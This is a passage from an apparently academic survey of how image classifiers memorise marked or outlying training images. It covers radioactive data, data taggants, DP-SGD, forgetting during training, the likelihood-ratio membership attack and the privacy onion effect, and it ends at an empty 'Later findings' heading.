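An older method needs a larger share but gives a finer measurement. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2020), in *Radioactive data*, marked between 1% and 20% of ImageNet with changes too faint to see. The mark is a direction in feature space. A classifier converts each image into a list of numbers, its features, and the last layer holds one weight vector per class. The predicted class is the one whose weight vector has the largest dot product with the features. The method works as follows:

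1. The owner of the data takes a trained ResNet-18, whose features are φ₀(x), and draws a random direction *u* for each class.
2. For each photograph *x* to be marked, the owner adjusts the pixels, within a fixed limit, to produce an image *x̃* that minimises

   −(φ₀(x̃) − φ₀(x)) · u + λ₁‖x̃ − x‖ + λ₂‖φ₀(x̃) − φ₀(x)‖.

The marking loss has one term that pushes an image's features towards its class's direction *u*, and two that keep the pixels and features close to the original. The label stays correct. If someone trains a new network from scratch on a dataset that includes the marked images, the weights for each marked class should shift towards its *u*. The new network has its own features φₜ(x), so the owner uses unmarked images to find a matrix *M* for which φ₀(x) ≈ Mφₜ(x), where φ₀(x) are the original features. The owner can then measure the cosine between each class's weights and its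 *u*. If the network never trained on the marked images, *u* is a random direction, and the cosine has mean 0 and a known distribution. This gives a p-value for each class, the probability of such a high cosine without training on the marks. Fisher's method combines the p-values of all 1,000 classes.

*Radioactive data* reports the combined p-values as base-10 logarithms, so −6.9 means a p-value of about one in eight million. The share here includes all marked images.

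| Network, trained on ImageNet | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | −4.85 | −12.63 | −48.8 | below −150 | – |
| ResNet-50 | −6.9 | −12.3 | −50.2 | −131.1 | below −150 |
| DenseNet-121 | −5.4 | −11.6 | −41.2 | −138.4 | below −150 |
| VGG-16 | −2.1 | −4.5 | −13.0 | −33.3 | −106.6 |

The accuracy of ResNet-18 fell by between 0.1 and 0.7 points, with no clear trend.

These p-values are extreme mainly because the test pools 1,000 classes. When 1% of images are marked, each class has about 13 of them. If the effect is similar in every class, a combined value of −6.9 requires the average cosine to exceed chance by about a fifth of a standard deviation, which would be too small to detect in any single class. The same rough calculation gives a little under one standard deviation at 10%. In ResNet-50, marking ten times as many images therefore strengthens the trace only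 four- to fivefold.

The marks remained a minor influence even at much larger shares. In a simplified experiment, Sablayrolles and colleagues added the mark directly to the features and retrained only the last layer. With half the images marked, each class's weights still had a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with the weights learned from unmarked images. The weights aligned more closely with the mark in classes that were harder for the network to classify. This fits the results with stripes, where a recognisable photograph made the network rely less on the mark.

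An owner who cannot see the weights but can read the network's full output probabilities can still detect the marks, with somewhat less confidence. Sablayrolles and colleagues trained a second network to imitate the outputs of a marked ResNet-18 and ran the same test on the copy. The combined logarithm was −1.6 with 1% of the images marked, −3.1 with 2% and −34.2 with 10%. A simpler test, which compares the loss on marked images with the loss on unmarked ones, revealed training on the marks only when they covered about 20% of the dataset. Part of the difference from MembershipTracker comes from the strength of the mark. The published image-quality figures imply that a radioactive mark changes a pixel by about 2 levels out of 255 on average, and MembershipTracker's mark by about 22. Comparing marked images with unmarked ones also weakens the test, because marked images are slightly harder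 to classify unless the network has learned the mark. MembershipTracker avoids this by marking the comparison images too.

Marking the comparison images also guards against a mistake that Sablayrolles and colleagues found in a preliminary trial. They blended a fixed pattern of random noise into ImageNet photographs of one class. The trained network was more confident about images with the pattern in about 90% of cases, but any other random noise had the same effect. The network had learned to associate noise in general with the class, so the result could not prove that it had been trained on that particular pattern.

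### How many copies a network needs

With both stripes and radioactive marks, the photograph also helps the network predict the label. *Data Taggants* includes a baseline without that help. The experimenters made images of random pixels, which they called keys, gave each one a random ImageNet label, and added plain copies to the training set. As with randomly labelled photographs, a network can only learn a key's label by memorising it.

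The experimenters trained DeiT-small, a vision transformer, for 100 passes over ImageNet with ten keys, and repeated the training four times. Random guessing would put the correct label first 0.1% of the time and among the top ten 1% of the time.

| Share of training set, all keys | Copies of each key | Correct label first | Correct label in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 1 or 2 | 7.5% | 10% |
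| 0.01% | about 13 | 15% | 100% |
| 0.1% | about 128 | 85% | 100% |

One or two copies were usually too few, even though the network processed each of them 100 times. With about 13 copies, the correct label always reached the top ten, but the network still gave a different answer most of the time, so counting only correct answers would have missed much of what it had memorised.

The experimenters then blended each key into photographs of its class at 20% weight, much as MembershipTracker blends in stripes, and tested the network on the key alone. With about 128 blended photographs per key, the correct label was in the top ten for only 55% of keys. At the two smaller shares, it was in the top ten for 10%. Plain copies of the keys had reached 100% with a tenth as many images. Blending a pattern into photographs evidently makes the network learn it more slowly on ImageNet, as it did on CIFAR-100.

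Data taggants are a subtler kind of mark, because the altered photographs never show the key. The experimenters alter photographs of the key's class so that training on them changes the weights in nearly the same direction as training on the key would. With 0.1% of ImageNet altered, the classifier's top ten predictions included the correct label for 87.5% of keys, but this fell to 5% at a share of 0.01% and to zero at 0.001%. The success at 0.1% also depended on knowing how the other party would train. When the two parties altered their training images in different ways, the rate was 32.5% for DeiT-small and 37.5% for ResNet-50, though the ResNet-50 rate had a standard deviation of 27.5 points between runs. These figures provide no evidence that convolution or attention makes a network much more receptive to such marks.

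### Marks that appear only once

If every image has its own mark, reducing the number of marked images should not weaken the memory of those that remain. The paired-copies method of Huang and colleagues offers a way to check this. Its owner publishes one of two versions of each photograph and later tests which version the network favours. In the harshest version of their test, the network returned only a label and the owner did not know the true labels. These are the numbers of successful detections in 20 runs:

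| Share of training set, one owner | Pairs of images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 8 | 20 |
| 2% | 1,000 | 11 | 20 |
| 5% | 2,500 | 19 | 20 |
| 10% | 5,000 | 20 | 20 |

When owners had 5,000 pairs available, the method needed about 300 of them on average to detect marked images on CIFAR-100 and about 2,300 on CIFAR-10. These averages match the table quite well, since detection is reliable where the owner has more pairs than the test needs and unreliable where the owner has fewer. They also explain the drop to 20% that Chen and Pattabiraman found at a share of 0.1%. At that share, an owner has at most 50 pairs, while even the version with full outputs needed about 95. Nothing in these results suggests that the network memorised each image less well.

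CIFAR-10 needs far more pairs because networks memorise less on it. Huang and colleagues' ResNet-18 reached about 94% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 74% on CIFAR-100. If training accuracy was close to 100% in both cases, the average memorisation scores were about 0.06 and 0.26.

Hartley and Tsaftaris (2022), in *Unintended memorisation of unique features in neural networks*, marked just one training image, the smallest possible number. They drew a letter A, five pixels high and wide, in the corner of an image from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10. A patient's name accidentally left on one hospital X-ray would be a similar mark. After training, they added either the letter or a random patch to images of the same class and compared the probabilities that the network gave to that class. In the clearest CIFAR-10 cases, the average probability was 4 to 6 percentage points higher with the letter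 than with random patches, for example 0.72 compared with 0.66.

This effect was unreliable. For some of the 100 images tested, the letter did worse than random patches, and on MNIST, changing only the random training seed could reverse the sign of the effect for the same image. The score also compares a letter with noise, so a network that reacts more strongly to letters in general could get a positive score without memorising anything. A mark on one image can affect a small network, but the evidence that it usually does is weak. Yang and colleagues found clearer effects with one to three images, but their strongest pattern covered the whole picture.

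Random changes to the training images, such as cropping and mirroring, can make a rare mark easier to learn. Hartley and Tsaftaris used a second score that needs only the network's outputs. Its average among CIFAR-10 images with a positive score rose from 0.018 to 0.13 when they added such changes. They suggest that the network in effect trains on many different images that share the letter. Sablayrolles and colleagues explain their results similarly. With 1% of ImageNet marked, random crops gave ResNet-18 a p-value of about 1 in 70,000, while central crops gave 0.22, which is no evidence.

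### Easier to detect, but with lower memorisation scores

When more images carry the same mark, the mark becomes easier to detect, but the memorisation score of each marked image can fall. These effects seem contradictory if detectability and the score are both supposed to measure memorisation.

The keys in *Data Taggants* are the simplest case. Let a(n) be the probability that a network labels a key correctly when the training set contains *n* copies of it. The memorisation score of one copy is the effect of leaving out that copy alone:

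score = a(n) − a(n − 1).

A test for the key responds to the effect of all the copies together:

total effect = a(n) − a(0).

The scores of the 1st, 2nd, 3rd and every later copy add up to the total effect, because the terms in between cancel. They cannot all be large, because a probability cannot rise above 1. With 128 copies, the total effect is about 0.85, so the average score is 0.85/128, or less than 0.01. With one or two copies, the total is only about 0.07, but each copy accounts for a much larger part of it. Judged by the score, the network has hardly memorised any of the 128 copies, although it has memorised the key far better than in the run with one or two.

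Marked photographs are less extreme because each one also contains its own details, such as an unusual teapot handle, that the network cannot learn from the contributor's other images. The memorisation score mostly measures what the network retained about the handle. The set-based test measures what it retained about both the stripes and the handle, averaged over the group.

A mark on a single image has the opposite effect. Hartley and Tsaftaris estimated how strongly training on an MNIST image affects the network's loss on that same image. Adding a letter to the image with the lowest influence in the dataset raised its estimate from about 10⁻¹³ to 75,000. Adding it to the image with the highest influence raised the estimate from 66,000 to 75,000. An ordinary digit can therefore become one of the most influential images when it carries a mark that no other image has. If 100 other images of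 the class had carried the same letter, each would probably have had far less influence.

The difference also matters for privacy guarantees. A differentially private training method limits how much any one example can affect the trained network. The limit is set by a number, ε, and Sablayrolles and colleagues note that it is *k* times as large for a group of *k* examples. A guarantee that hides the use of any single picture well may therefore do little to hide that a network was trained on 125 pictures from the same person.

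## What weakens the memory of marked images, and at what cost

Chen and Pattabiraman tested how firmly networks trained with marked images retain them by trying several methods, including differentially private training. They ran these tests only on CIFAR-100. Except where noted, one contributor had marked 25 images, or 0.1% of the training set, and each figure is an average over five contributors.

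The table gives the false positive rate of the set-based test when its threshold is just high enough to detect every contributor. A higher rate means a weaker memory, because more groups of unused images have an average loss as low as that of the marked images.

| Change to training or to the network | False positive rate at 100% true positives | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00% | 66.34% |
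| Mixup | 0.00% | – |
| Pruning 70% of the weights | 0.02% | 11.8 points lower |
| HAMP | 0.83% | 1.42 points lower |
| SELENA | 0.97% | 2.17 points lower |
| 15 random augmentations per image | 11.54% | 54.09% |
| DP-SGD, noise 0.01 | 0.01% | 60.10% |
| DP-SGD, noise 0.03 | 0.02% | 57.26% |
| DP-SGD, noise 0.05 | 0.38% | 54.70% |
| DP-SGD, noise 0.2 | 1.07% | 51.56% |
| DP-SGD, noise 0.3 | 3.10% | 50.03% |

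Mixup trains the network on weighted averages of two images, with labels mixed in the same proportion. Detection of marked images stayed perfect at all seven mixup strengths, with a false-positive rate of zero. The losses on marked images may still have risen, but not enough to cause false positives.

Pruning sets the weights closest to zero to zero. Removing 70% of the weights lowered accuracy by 11.8 points, but the false positive rate was only 0.02%, or one false alarm among 5,000 comparison groups, so the network still retained the marks after losing much of its ability to classify ordinary photographs.

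HAMP, an earlier method by Chen and Pattabiraman, trains a network to make less confident predictions. SELENA trains several networks on different subsets of the data, then trains a final network to imitate, for each image, the outputs of the networks that did not train on that image. Both methods raised the loss on marked images and lowered accuracy only slightly. DP-SGD needed a noise level of 0.2 to reach a similar false positive rate, and its accuracy fell by about 15 points. SELENA's design may explain why the marks survived it. A network that never trained on one marked lobster image would still have trained on others with the same stripes, so it could pass the link between the stripes and the label on to the final network.

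Heavy augmentation weakened the memory more than anything else in the table. Chen and Pattabiraman applied between 3 and 15 random changes, such as rotations and colour shifts, to each training image. Moderate augmentation had little effect on detection, but 15 changes raised the false positive rate to 11.54%. DP-SGD with noise of 0.05 gave about the same accuracy, but a false positive rate of only 0.38%. Heavy augmentation may have had more effect because rotations and colour shifts distort the stripes as well as the lobster, so the network rarely trains on the exact pattern that the contributor later submits. Milder changes leave most of a pattern intact, and they made rare marks easier to learn in the experiments with radioactive data and with single letters.

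Early stopping and dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training) are common precautions against overfitting, but they also did little to weaken the memory of marked images. With either one, the false positive rate stayed below 0.1% unless the settings were so extreme that accuracy fell by more than 10 points.

Operators can also limit a trained network's output, for example to its top label, but this does not change what the network has memorised. With 100 contributors and access only to these labels, the test still detected every contributor at a false positive rate of 0.04%.

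### How DP-SGD limits the effect of one image

For each image, training computes a gradient, a list of numbers that gives the direction in which changing the weights would alter the loss fastest. Ordinary training averages the gradients in a batch. An unusual image tends to have a high loss and a long gradient, so it can have a large effect on the average. DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent, limits this effect in three steps:

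1. It computes the gradient gᵢ of each image separately.
2. It shortens ("clips") every gradient longer than a fixed length C:

   ḡᵢ = gᵢ × min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖).

3. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, and divides by the batch size B:

   G = (1/B) × (Σ ḡᵢ + noise).

Chen and Pattabiraman set C to 1, so a marked image with a gradient of length 20 contributes no more than an ordinary image with a gradient of length 1. In the direction of the marked image's gradient, the noise has a typical size of σ. The noise usually hides the image's contribution to a single step if σ is 2, but the contribution can be more than three times as large as the noise if σ is 0.3.

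The noise levels in the table are therefore low, and Chen and Pattabiraman call the resulting guarantee loose. By comparison, Shanmugam, Barnes and Taylor needed a σ between 0.88 and 2.49, depending on the batch size, to guarantee ε = 4 on CIFAR-10 in *Spectral Gradient Orthogonalization Improves Differentially Private Training at Scale* (2026).

Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, give the standard definition of the guarantee. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in one image. For every set S of possible trained networks,

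P(training on D gives a network in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a network in S) + δ,

where δ is a very small number, usually well below one divided by the number of training images. A smaller ε means a stricter guarantee. If S contains the networks on which some membership test flags the image, the definition becomes a limit on that test:

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ.

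At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a guarantee of ε = 1 limits the true positive rate to about 0.27%. With ε = 8, the factor e^ε is almost 3,000, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing at that false positive rate. Actual tests usually have true positive rates far below the limit.

For a contributor's 25 images, ε is 25 times as large, because the inequality has to be applied once for each image removed. A group has less protection because images with the same stripes and the same label push the weights partly in the same direction. Clipping limits each push to length 1, but 25 images in the same batch can together push up to 25 times as far, and the noise is no larger than for one image. When the images fall into different batches, their pushes still add up, while the noise from different steps partly cancels out.

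The CIFAR-100 results show this difference. At a noise level of 0.01, catching every marked image meant a false positive rate of 47.22% for the single-image test but only 0.01% for the set-based test. The average loss was 0.16 on the marked images and 4.13 on the unused comparison images. The losses on 25 marked images would therefore add up to only about 4, so at most a few of those images can have had losses typical of unused ones. Those few would be enough to give the single-image test a high false positive rate, because its threshold must be high enough to catch the marked image with the highest loss.

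At this level, the noise is only a hundredth of the clipping length, so it probably explains little of the 6-point loss of accuracy. Clipping and the other changes that DP-SGD requires are more likely causes. Mokhtari and colleagues explain that one of these changes is giving up batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales a network's activations using statistics from the whole batch. Batch normalisation mixes information from different images, which makes it impossible to limit the effect of one.

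### Fine-tuning on clean images

Fine-tuning, or continuing to train a finished network on further data, gave very different results with one contributor and with 25. Chen and Pattabiraman trained the network for 20 more passes over 5,000 to 20,000 unmarked CIFAR-100 images. They tried a range of learning rates, which set the size of each change to the weights, and reported the most accurate network. With one contributor, the false positive rate stayed at 0% in every case, although accuracy rose to 69.66% with 20,000 images. With 25 contributors, fine-tuning on 20,000 images raised the false positive rate to 42.84%, and accuracy was still 67.30%.

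Part of the difference may come from how the rate is calculated, rather than from the network retaining 25 sets of stripes less firmly than one. The threshold has to be high enough to catch all 25 contributors, so the contributor with the highest average loss determines the result. Fine-tuning could have erased the memory of one contributor's images and left the other 24 sets as detectable as before. If it erases one set in 25, five randomly chosen contributors would all escape erasure about 82% of the time, and the experiment with one contributor would show no effect.

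The two experiments may also have used different learning rates. The network with 25 contributors ended up 2.4 points less accurate than the one with a single contributor. The extra marks are unlikely to be the reason, because without fine-tuning, accuracy was barely lower with 20 contributors than with one. A larger learning rate would change the weights more and could erase more of the memory. Chen and Pattabiraman do not report the learning rate for the 25-contributor run. They also do not report separate results for each contributor, which would show whether the memory weakened for all contributors or only some.

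On CIFAR-100, the memory of a mark sometimes survives 20 passes over clean data. There is no corresponding test on an ImageNet network with marked images.

### Forgetting during ImageNet training

An ImageNet experiment tested whether a network forgets unmarked images after it stops training on them. In *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-50 for 50 of its 90 passes over ImageNet and then made two copies. They trained only one copy on an extra batch of images, repeating the batch ten times, and then continued training both copies on the ordinary training set. At intervals, they used a membership test to infer from the copies' outputs which one had trained on the extra images. The test had an unusual advantage because it could also use the network's outputs from just before the split.

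Jagielski and colleagues measured precision, the fraction of the test's positive results that were correct, at a false positive rate of 10%. Guessing would give 50%. Precision was very high at first and fell to about 65% over the next ten passes. That corresponds to a true positive rate of about 19%, so a faint trace of the images remained.

How long the trace lasted depended mainly on how often the image was used and how difficult it was. After ten uses of an image, precision took about 20,000 steps, or four passes, to fall below 70%. After a single use, it was below 70% within 200 steps. Whether the ten uses came all at once or one per pass made little difference. The trace faded more slowly for images that were difficult for a fully trained network than for easy ones.

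When an image was used in training mattered mostly around changes in the learning rate. The schedule cut the rate to a tenth at pass 60, and images used just before the cut left a longer-lasting trace because all later updates were a tenth as large and did less to overwrite it.

The network remembered the images for longer than accuracy alone would have suggested. For difficult images used ten times, accuracy had levelled off after about 20,000 steps, as if the network had completely forgotten them, but the membership test still had a precision of about 70%.

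Jagielski and colleagues suggest that networks forget because training uses the other images in random order. In an experiment on Fashion-MNIST, a tester who knew the exact order could repeat the training with and without the examples in question. This tester was right 97% of the time about examples from the fifth pass, even after 95 passes. For testers who don't know the order, the researchers proved a limit in a much simpler problem, estimating the mean of random data by gradient descent. Two runs begin with opposite examples, *v* and −*v*, and then each take *k* further steps on randomly drawn data. The Rényi divergence of order α, which measures how easily one can tell the two sets of possible outcomes apart, is at most

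(2α/k) × vᵀΣ⁻¹v,

where Σ describes how the data vary. The limit shrinks as training continues and is higher for an example far from the typical data. Both effects match the ImageNet results, though the proof does not cover neural networks.

Before fine-tuning, the CIFAR-100 network had trained about 2,500 times on images with a contributor's stripes, 100 times on each of 25 images. Fine-tuning then showed it clean images 400,000 times in total. By comparison, ten passes over ImageNet show a network almost 13 million images, counting repeats, and even then the traces of images used only ten times had not quite disappeared. It is therefore unsurprising that some marks survived fine-tuning. The CIFAR-100 tests are too short to show how long a mark would last in much longer training.

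### Differentially private training on ImageNet

On ImageNet, differential privacy lowers accuracy far more when the network is trained from scratch, starting from random weights and using no photographs other than the private ones. *TAN Without a Burn* (2022) lists an early accuracy of 6.2% at ε = 13.2 and a later one of 32.4% at ε = 8, and improved on both by choosing the training settings with trial runs that needed little compute. *Differentially Private Image Classification by Learning Priors from Random Processes* (2023) first trained the network on images generated by random processes, which contain no private data.

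More recent methods change how the network uses the noisy gradients. DP-MicroAdam (Hudişteanu, Kalinin and Cyffers, 2025) updates only the weights with the largest accumulated gradients at each step. Shanmugam and colleagues tested DP-Muon, which keeps the main directions of a noisy gradient but gives them equal strength.

| Method, trained from scratch on ImageNet | ε | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
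| Settings from cheap trial runs (2022) | 8 | 39.2% |
| Preparation with artificial images (2023) | 8 | 39.39% |
| DP-MicroAdam (2025) | 8 | 38.1% |
| DP-Muon (2026) | 8 | 27.32% |
| DP-Muon (2026) | 4 | 20.97% |

The networks differ, so the table is not a fair ranking of the methods. Plain DP-SGD reached 24.60% at ε = 8 and 18.47% at ε = 4 in the same set-up as DP-Muon. The 39.39% may not be the record, because Shanmugam and colleagues credit another method, DiSK, with the best reported result for training from scratch. Results also vary between attempts, and the researchers who used artificial images could not reproduce the 39.2% with the published code. All these accuracies are far below the 75% that ResNet-50 reached in ordinary training with marked images.

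Measurements by Shanmugam and colleagues help explain the gap. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 4, the noise in the gradient was about 17 times as large as the useful signal with batches of 256 images, but smaller than the signal with batches of 4,096. On CIFAR-100, the signal was only a fifth as large as the noise even with the larger batches. ImageNet has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-100, which probably makes the problem worse.

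Pre-training on other photographs recovers most of the accuracy lost to differential privacy. *Toward Training at ImageNet Scale with Differential Privacy* (Kurakin, Song and colleagues, 2022) reports 47.9% for a ResNet-18 at ε = 10, which later work classes as private fine-tuning. *Differentially Private Image Classification from Features* (2022) reports 88% at ε = 8 for a large vision transformer with only its last layer trained on ImageNet, compared with 88.9% without privacy. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023) reports 88.5% at ε = 8.

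The two figures near 88% come from networks that had already learned most of what they needed from other photographs, which the privacy guarantee doesn't cover. They therefore don't show that a network can learn ImageNet privately with almost no loss of accuracy. A marked image in the pre-training data would have no formal protection. When the pre-training was also differentially private, as in *ViP* (2023), accuracy at ε = 8 was 50.3%.

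None of these studies tested whether the networks retained marked images. The privacy guarantee is too weak to rule out detection for a contributor with 125 images, because ε = 8 for one image becomes ε = 1,000 for the group. Detection might still fail, because the noise needed for ε = 8 is probably much stronger than any that Chen and Pattabiraman tried. Testing this would take at least one long training run with marked images in the data. The DP-MicroAdam run took 8.5 days on eight H100 processors.

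## Why outliers are easiest to detect, and why being an outlier is relative

A contributor who marks photographs makes them outliers on purpose, but datasets also contain natural outliers. Training on these leaves a much clearer trace than training on typical photographs. Much of the evidence comes from the likelihood-ratio attack, the stronger membership test that Carlini and colleagues developed because the simple loss test worked badly. In later experiments with the same attack, removing the outliers from a dataset turned other images into outliers.

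### The likelihood-ratio attack

The attack tests one image at a time, as follows:

1. The tester trains many comparison networks, each on a random half of the available images, so that half of the networks have trained on any given image.
2. For each comparison network, the tester takes the probability *p* that it gives to the image's correct class and converts it to φ = log(p / (1 − p)).
3. The tester fits one bell curve to the values of φ from networks that trained on the image, and another to the values from networks that did not.
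4. The tester computes φ for the network under test and compares the heights of the two curves at that value:

   Λ = height of the "trained on it" curve ÷ height of the "not trained on it" curve.

5. If Λ is above a threshold, the tester concludes that the network trained on the image.

The conversion to φ matters because probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1, whereas φ can take any value and roughly follows a bell curve. The tester can use the curve to estimate how rare an extreme value is. With only a count from 128 networks that never trained on the image, the tester could not aim for a false positive rate below 1 in 128. If both curves are accurate, no other test based on φ can detect the image more often at the same false positive rate.

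Here is an example with invented numbers. All four bell curves have a standard deviation of 1.

| | Typical photograph | Odd photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Average φ, networks not trained on it | 5 (p = 0.993) | −2 (p = 0.12) |
| Average φ, networks trained on it | 6 (p = 0.998) | 4 (p = 0.98) |
| φ of the network under test | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| Loss of the network under test | 0.0015 | 0.030 |
| Λ | 2.7 | 3.3 million |
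| True positive rate at 0.1% false positives | 2% | 99.8% |

The simple loss test would rate the typical photograph as more likely to be a training image, because its loss is 20 times lower. But that is weak evidence that the network trained on it, because a network that hadn't would also have a very low loss on it. A network that had never trained on the odd photograph would almost never give that photograph's class a probability of 0.97.

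Here, an outlier is an image on which networks have a high loss unless they train on it. Carlini and colleagues point out that this is separate from how closely a network fits the image after training on it, and some outliers keep a fairly high loss even then. The easiest images to detect are outliers that the network can fit.

With 256 comparison networks and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack detected 8.4% of the training images on CIFAR-10 and 27.6% on CIFAR-100. The best earlier methods detected 2.2% and 7.4%. The gap between training and test accuracy predicted these rates poorly. The attack detected about 100 times as many training images for some CIFAR-10 networks as for others with the same gap. This is possible if the networks spread their memorisation differently across the images, because the gap determines only the average memorisation score.

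For ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues used a ResNet-50 and 64 comparison networks. The attack ranked a random member above a random non-member 76.5% of the time, compared with 72.0% on CIFAR-10 and 92.5% on CIFAR-100, where guessing would give 50%. At very low false positive rates, however, it found a smaller fraction of members on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. The ResNet-50 apparently retained more about its training images on average, but a smaller fraction of them stood out strongly. The smaller number of comparison networks may explain part of this, though on CIFAR-10 using more than 64 helped only a little.

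### Mislabelled and out-of-distribution images

To find out what makes an image easy to detect, Carlini and colleagues added 1,000 unusual images to the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. They then measured how far apart the two bell curves were for each image:

d = |μ_in − μ_out| / (σ_in + σ_out),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each curve. In the invented example, *d* is 0.5 for the typical photograph and 3 for the odd one.

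Ordinary CIFAR-10 images had values close to 0. Correctly labelled ImageNet photographs of the same ten kinds of object had somewhat higher values, although they differ only slightly from CIFAR-10 images. CIFAR-100 images with random labels had higher values still, and CIFAR-10 test images with random labels had the highest.

An ordinary horse with the wrong label is easier to detect than a lobster in a dataset that has no other lobsters, probably because the other training images teach the network to recognise horses. Without training on the mislabelled horse, the network gives its label, "ship", a tiny probability, and training has to raise this almost to 1. For a lobster, none of the ten labels is right and the network's initial predictions are less confident, so φ has less far to rise. Ease of detection seems to depend more on how strongly the rest of the dataset contradicts the label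 than on how strange the picture looks.

Other kinds of model show a similar pattern. In *Captured by Captions*, Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025) studied CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. They measured an average memorisation of 0.586 for wrongly captioned COCO pairs and 0.44 for correctly captioned ones, on a scale designed for such models. In *From Modes to Memories*, López Amado, Fumero and Locatello (2026) trained diffusion models, which generate pictures, on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images plus copies of added images. They could detect memorisation of an added image only from about eight copies if it came from CIFAR-10, from four if it showed a house number, and from one if it showed a coloured handwritten digit.

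Out-of-distribution images are not always easy to detect, though. In *Why Train More?*, Choi, Tople and colleagues (2023) mixed images from other datasets into MNIST and scored them with standard detectors of out-of-distribution images. The rank correlation between these scores and *d* never exceeded 0.551, where 1 would mean the same order. The memorisation score was a better predictor. For a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10 alone, the likelihood-ratio attack detected 15.25% of all members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, but 95.47% of those with a memorisation score above 0.8.

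Choi and colleagues also proved a link between the score and detection. Imagine a tester who flags an image whenever the network labels it correctly. This test's true positive rate is P(correct | image in training), and its false positive rate is P(correct | image left out). The difference between them is exactly the memorisation score. The best possible test must do at least as well, so

largest possible (true positive rate − false positive rate) ≥ memorisation score.

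The theorem's guarantee is limited. For an image with a score of 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75, this simple test has a false positive rate of 20%, and the theorem does not establish that any test could detect the image at a false positive rate of 0.1%. It also sets no upper limit on detection. In the experiments, as Choi and colleagues note, the score and the attack are bound to agree to some extent because they rest on almost the same comparison.

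They then compared three ways of choosing images to add to a dataset. The table gives the true positive rate for the added images, again at a 0.1% false positive rate.

| Added images | Main dataset | Random choice | Smallest of five clusters | High memorisation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 54.42% | 89.76% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, distorted | CIFAR-10 | 36.73% | 29.55% | 98.01% |
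| House numbers | MNIST | 51.5% | 78.71% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST | 44.15% | 32.44% | 96.51% |

The last column differs from the random choice in two ways. In the first row, for example, Choi and colleagues began with 1,000 CIFAR-100 images and kept only the 254 with the highest scores. This selected the more memorised images but also removed most of the others, and accuracy on new CIFAR-100 images fell from 35% to 11%. Each remaining image had fewer similar images alongside it in training, which alone may have made it easier to detect.

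### The onion effect

In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) tested how removing some images affects the exposure of others, meaning how easily the attack can detect them. They trained 200,000 small networks on random halves of the data to measure the exposure of every image in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They then deleted the 5,000 most exposed images from each dataset, a tenth of its images. Most of these were atypical, and some were mislabelled. Finally, they trained new networks on the remaining 45,000 images and repeated the attack. Accuracy fell by at most two percentage points.

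On CIFAR-10, at a false positive rate of 0.01%, the results were:

| Training set | Images tested | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 images | All 50,000 | 1.5% |
| All 50,000 images | The 45,000 less exposed ones | 0.1% |
| The 45,000 less exposed images | The same 45,000 | 0.6% |

If an image's exposure did not depend on the other images, the last two rates would be equal. The attack initially detected about 375 of a typical network's 25,000 training images. After the deletion, the expected number was about 23 of 22,500, but the attack detected about 135. The deletion had exposed images that were previously safe.

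Carlini and colleagues used CIFAR-10 to test several explanations for why some images looked safe the first time and exposed the second. Random measurement error was an unlikely cause, because when they split the networks into two independent sets of 100,000 and listed the 5,000 most exposed images from each, the lists shared 4,974 images. It was also unlikely that every image simply mattered more in a smaller dataset, because deleting 5,000 random images, or the 5,000 least exposed ones, hardly changed the results of the attack.

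Another possible explanation was that a network can memorise only so many images, so deleting some lets it memorise others. To test this, the researchers replaced the deleted images with 5,000 CIFAR-100 images with random labels, which a network can fit only by memorising them. If the explanation were right, the other 45,000 images should have become less exposed again, but they stayed about as exposed as before. The effect also persisted when the researchers removed 5,275 duplicates from CIFAR-10, and when they deleted the outliers in 50 rounds of 100, measuring exposure again each time.

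Their explanation is that the deleted images had been masking similar ones, as near-copies and photographs with the same stripes do to a greater degree. Suppose a dataset contains a picture of a camel-shaped teapot and a few pictures of other animal-shaped teapots. To use invented numbers, networks might label the camel teapot correctly 95% of the time after training on it and 70% of the time without it, because the other teapots help. Its memorisation score is the difference, 0.25. If someone deletes the other teapots, the 70% might fall to 20%, which would raise the score to 0.75 even though the picture and its label haven't changed. Training on CIFAR-100 images with random labels doesn't help a network recognise teapots or horses, so those images can't mask anything.

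To test this, Carlini and colleagues looked for the images that made a particular target harder to detect. For each of the other training images, they averaged the attack's accuracy on the target over all networks that had not trained on that image. They then deleted the 25 images whose absence raised this accuracy most. The table gives the attack's advantage, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for an attack that is always right.

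| Ten target images | Advantage before | Advantage after deleting 25 images |
|---|---|---|
| Those that the first deletion exposed most | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Chosen at random | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Initially safe | 0.02 | 0.14 |

For the images in the top row, deleting all 5,000 outliers raised the advantage to 0.80. Deleting 25 well-chosen images per target therefore produced more than half of that increase. Masking is evidently local, with each image depending on a small number of others. But these ten targets are the most extreme cases, and the effect on a random image was much smaller.

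People whose pictures are most exposed have the most reason to ask a company to delete those pictures, but each deletion can expose someone else. An attacker could request the deletion of particular images to expose a target. An audit that finds an image safe is valid only for the exact training set it examined.

Adding copies of an exposed image to the training set would not protect it either. The copies would be there only if the original was, so the tester would have to distinguish a network trained on two or more copies from one trained on none, which is easier than distinguishing a network trained on one copy from one trained on none.

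### Later findings

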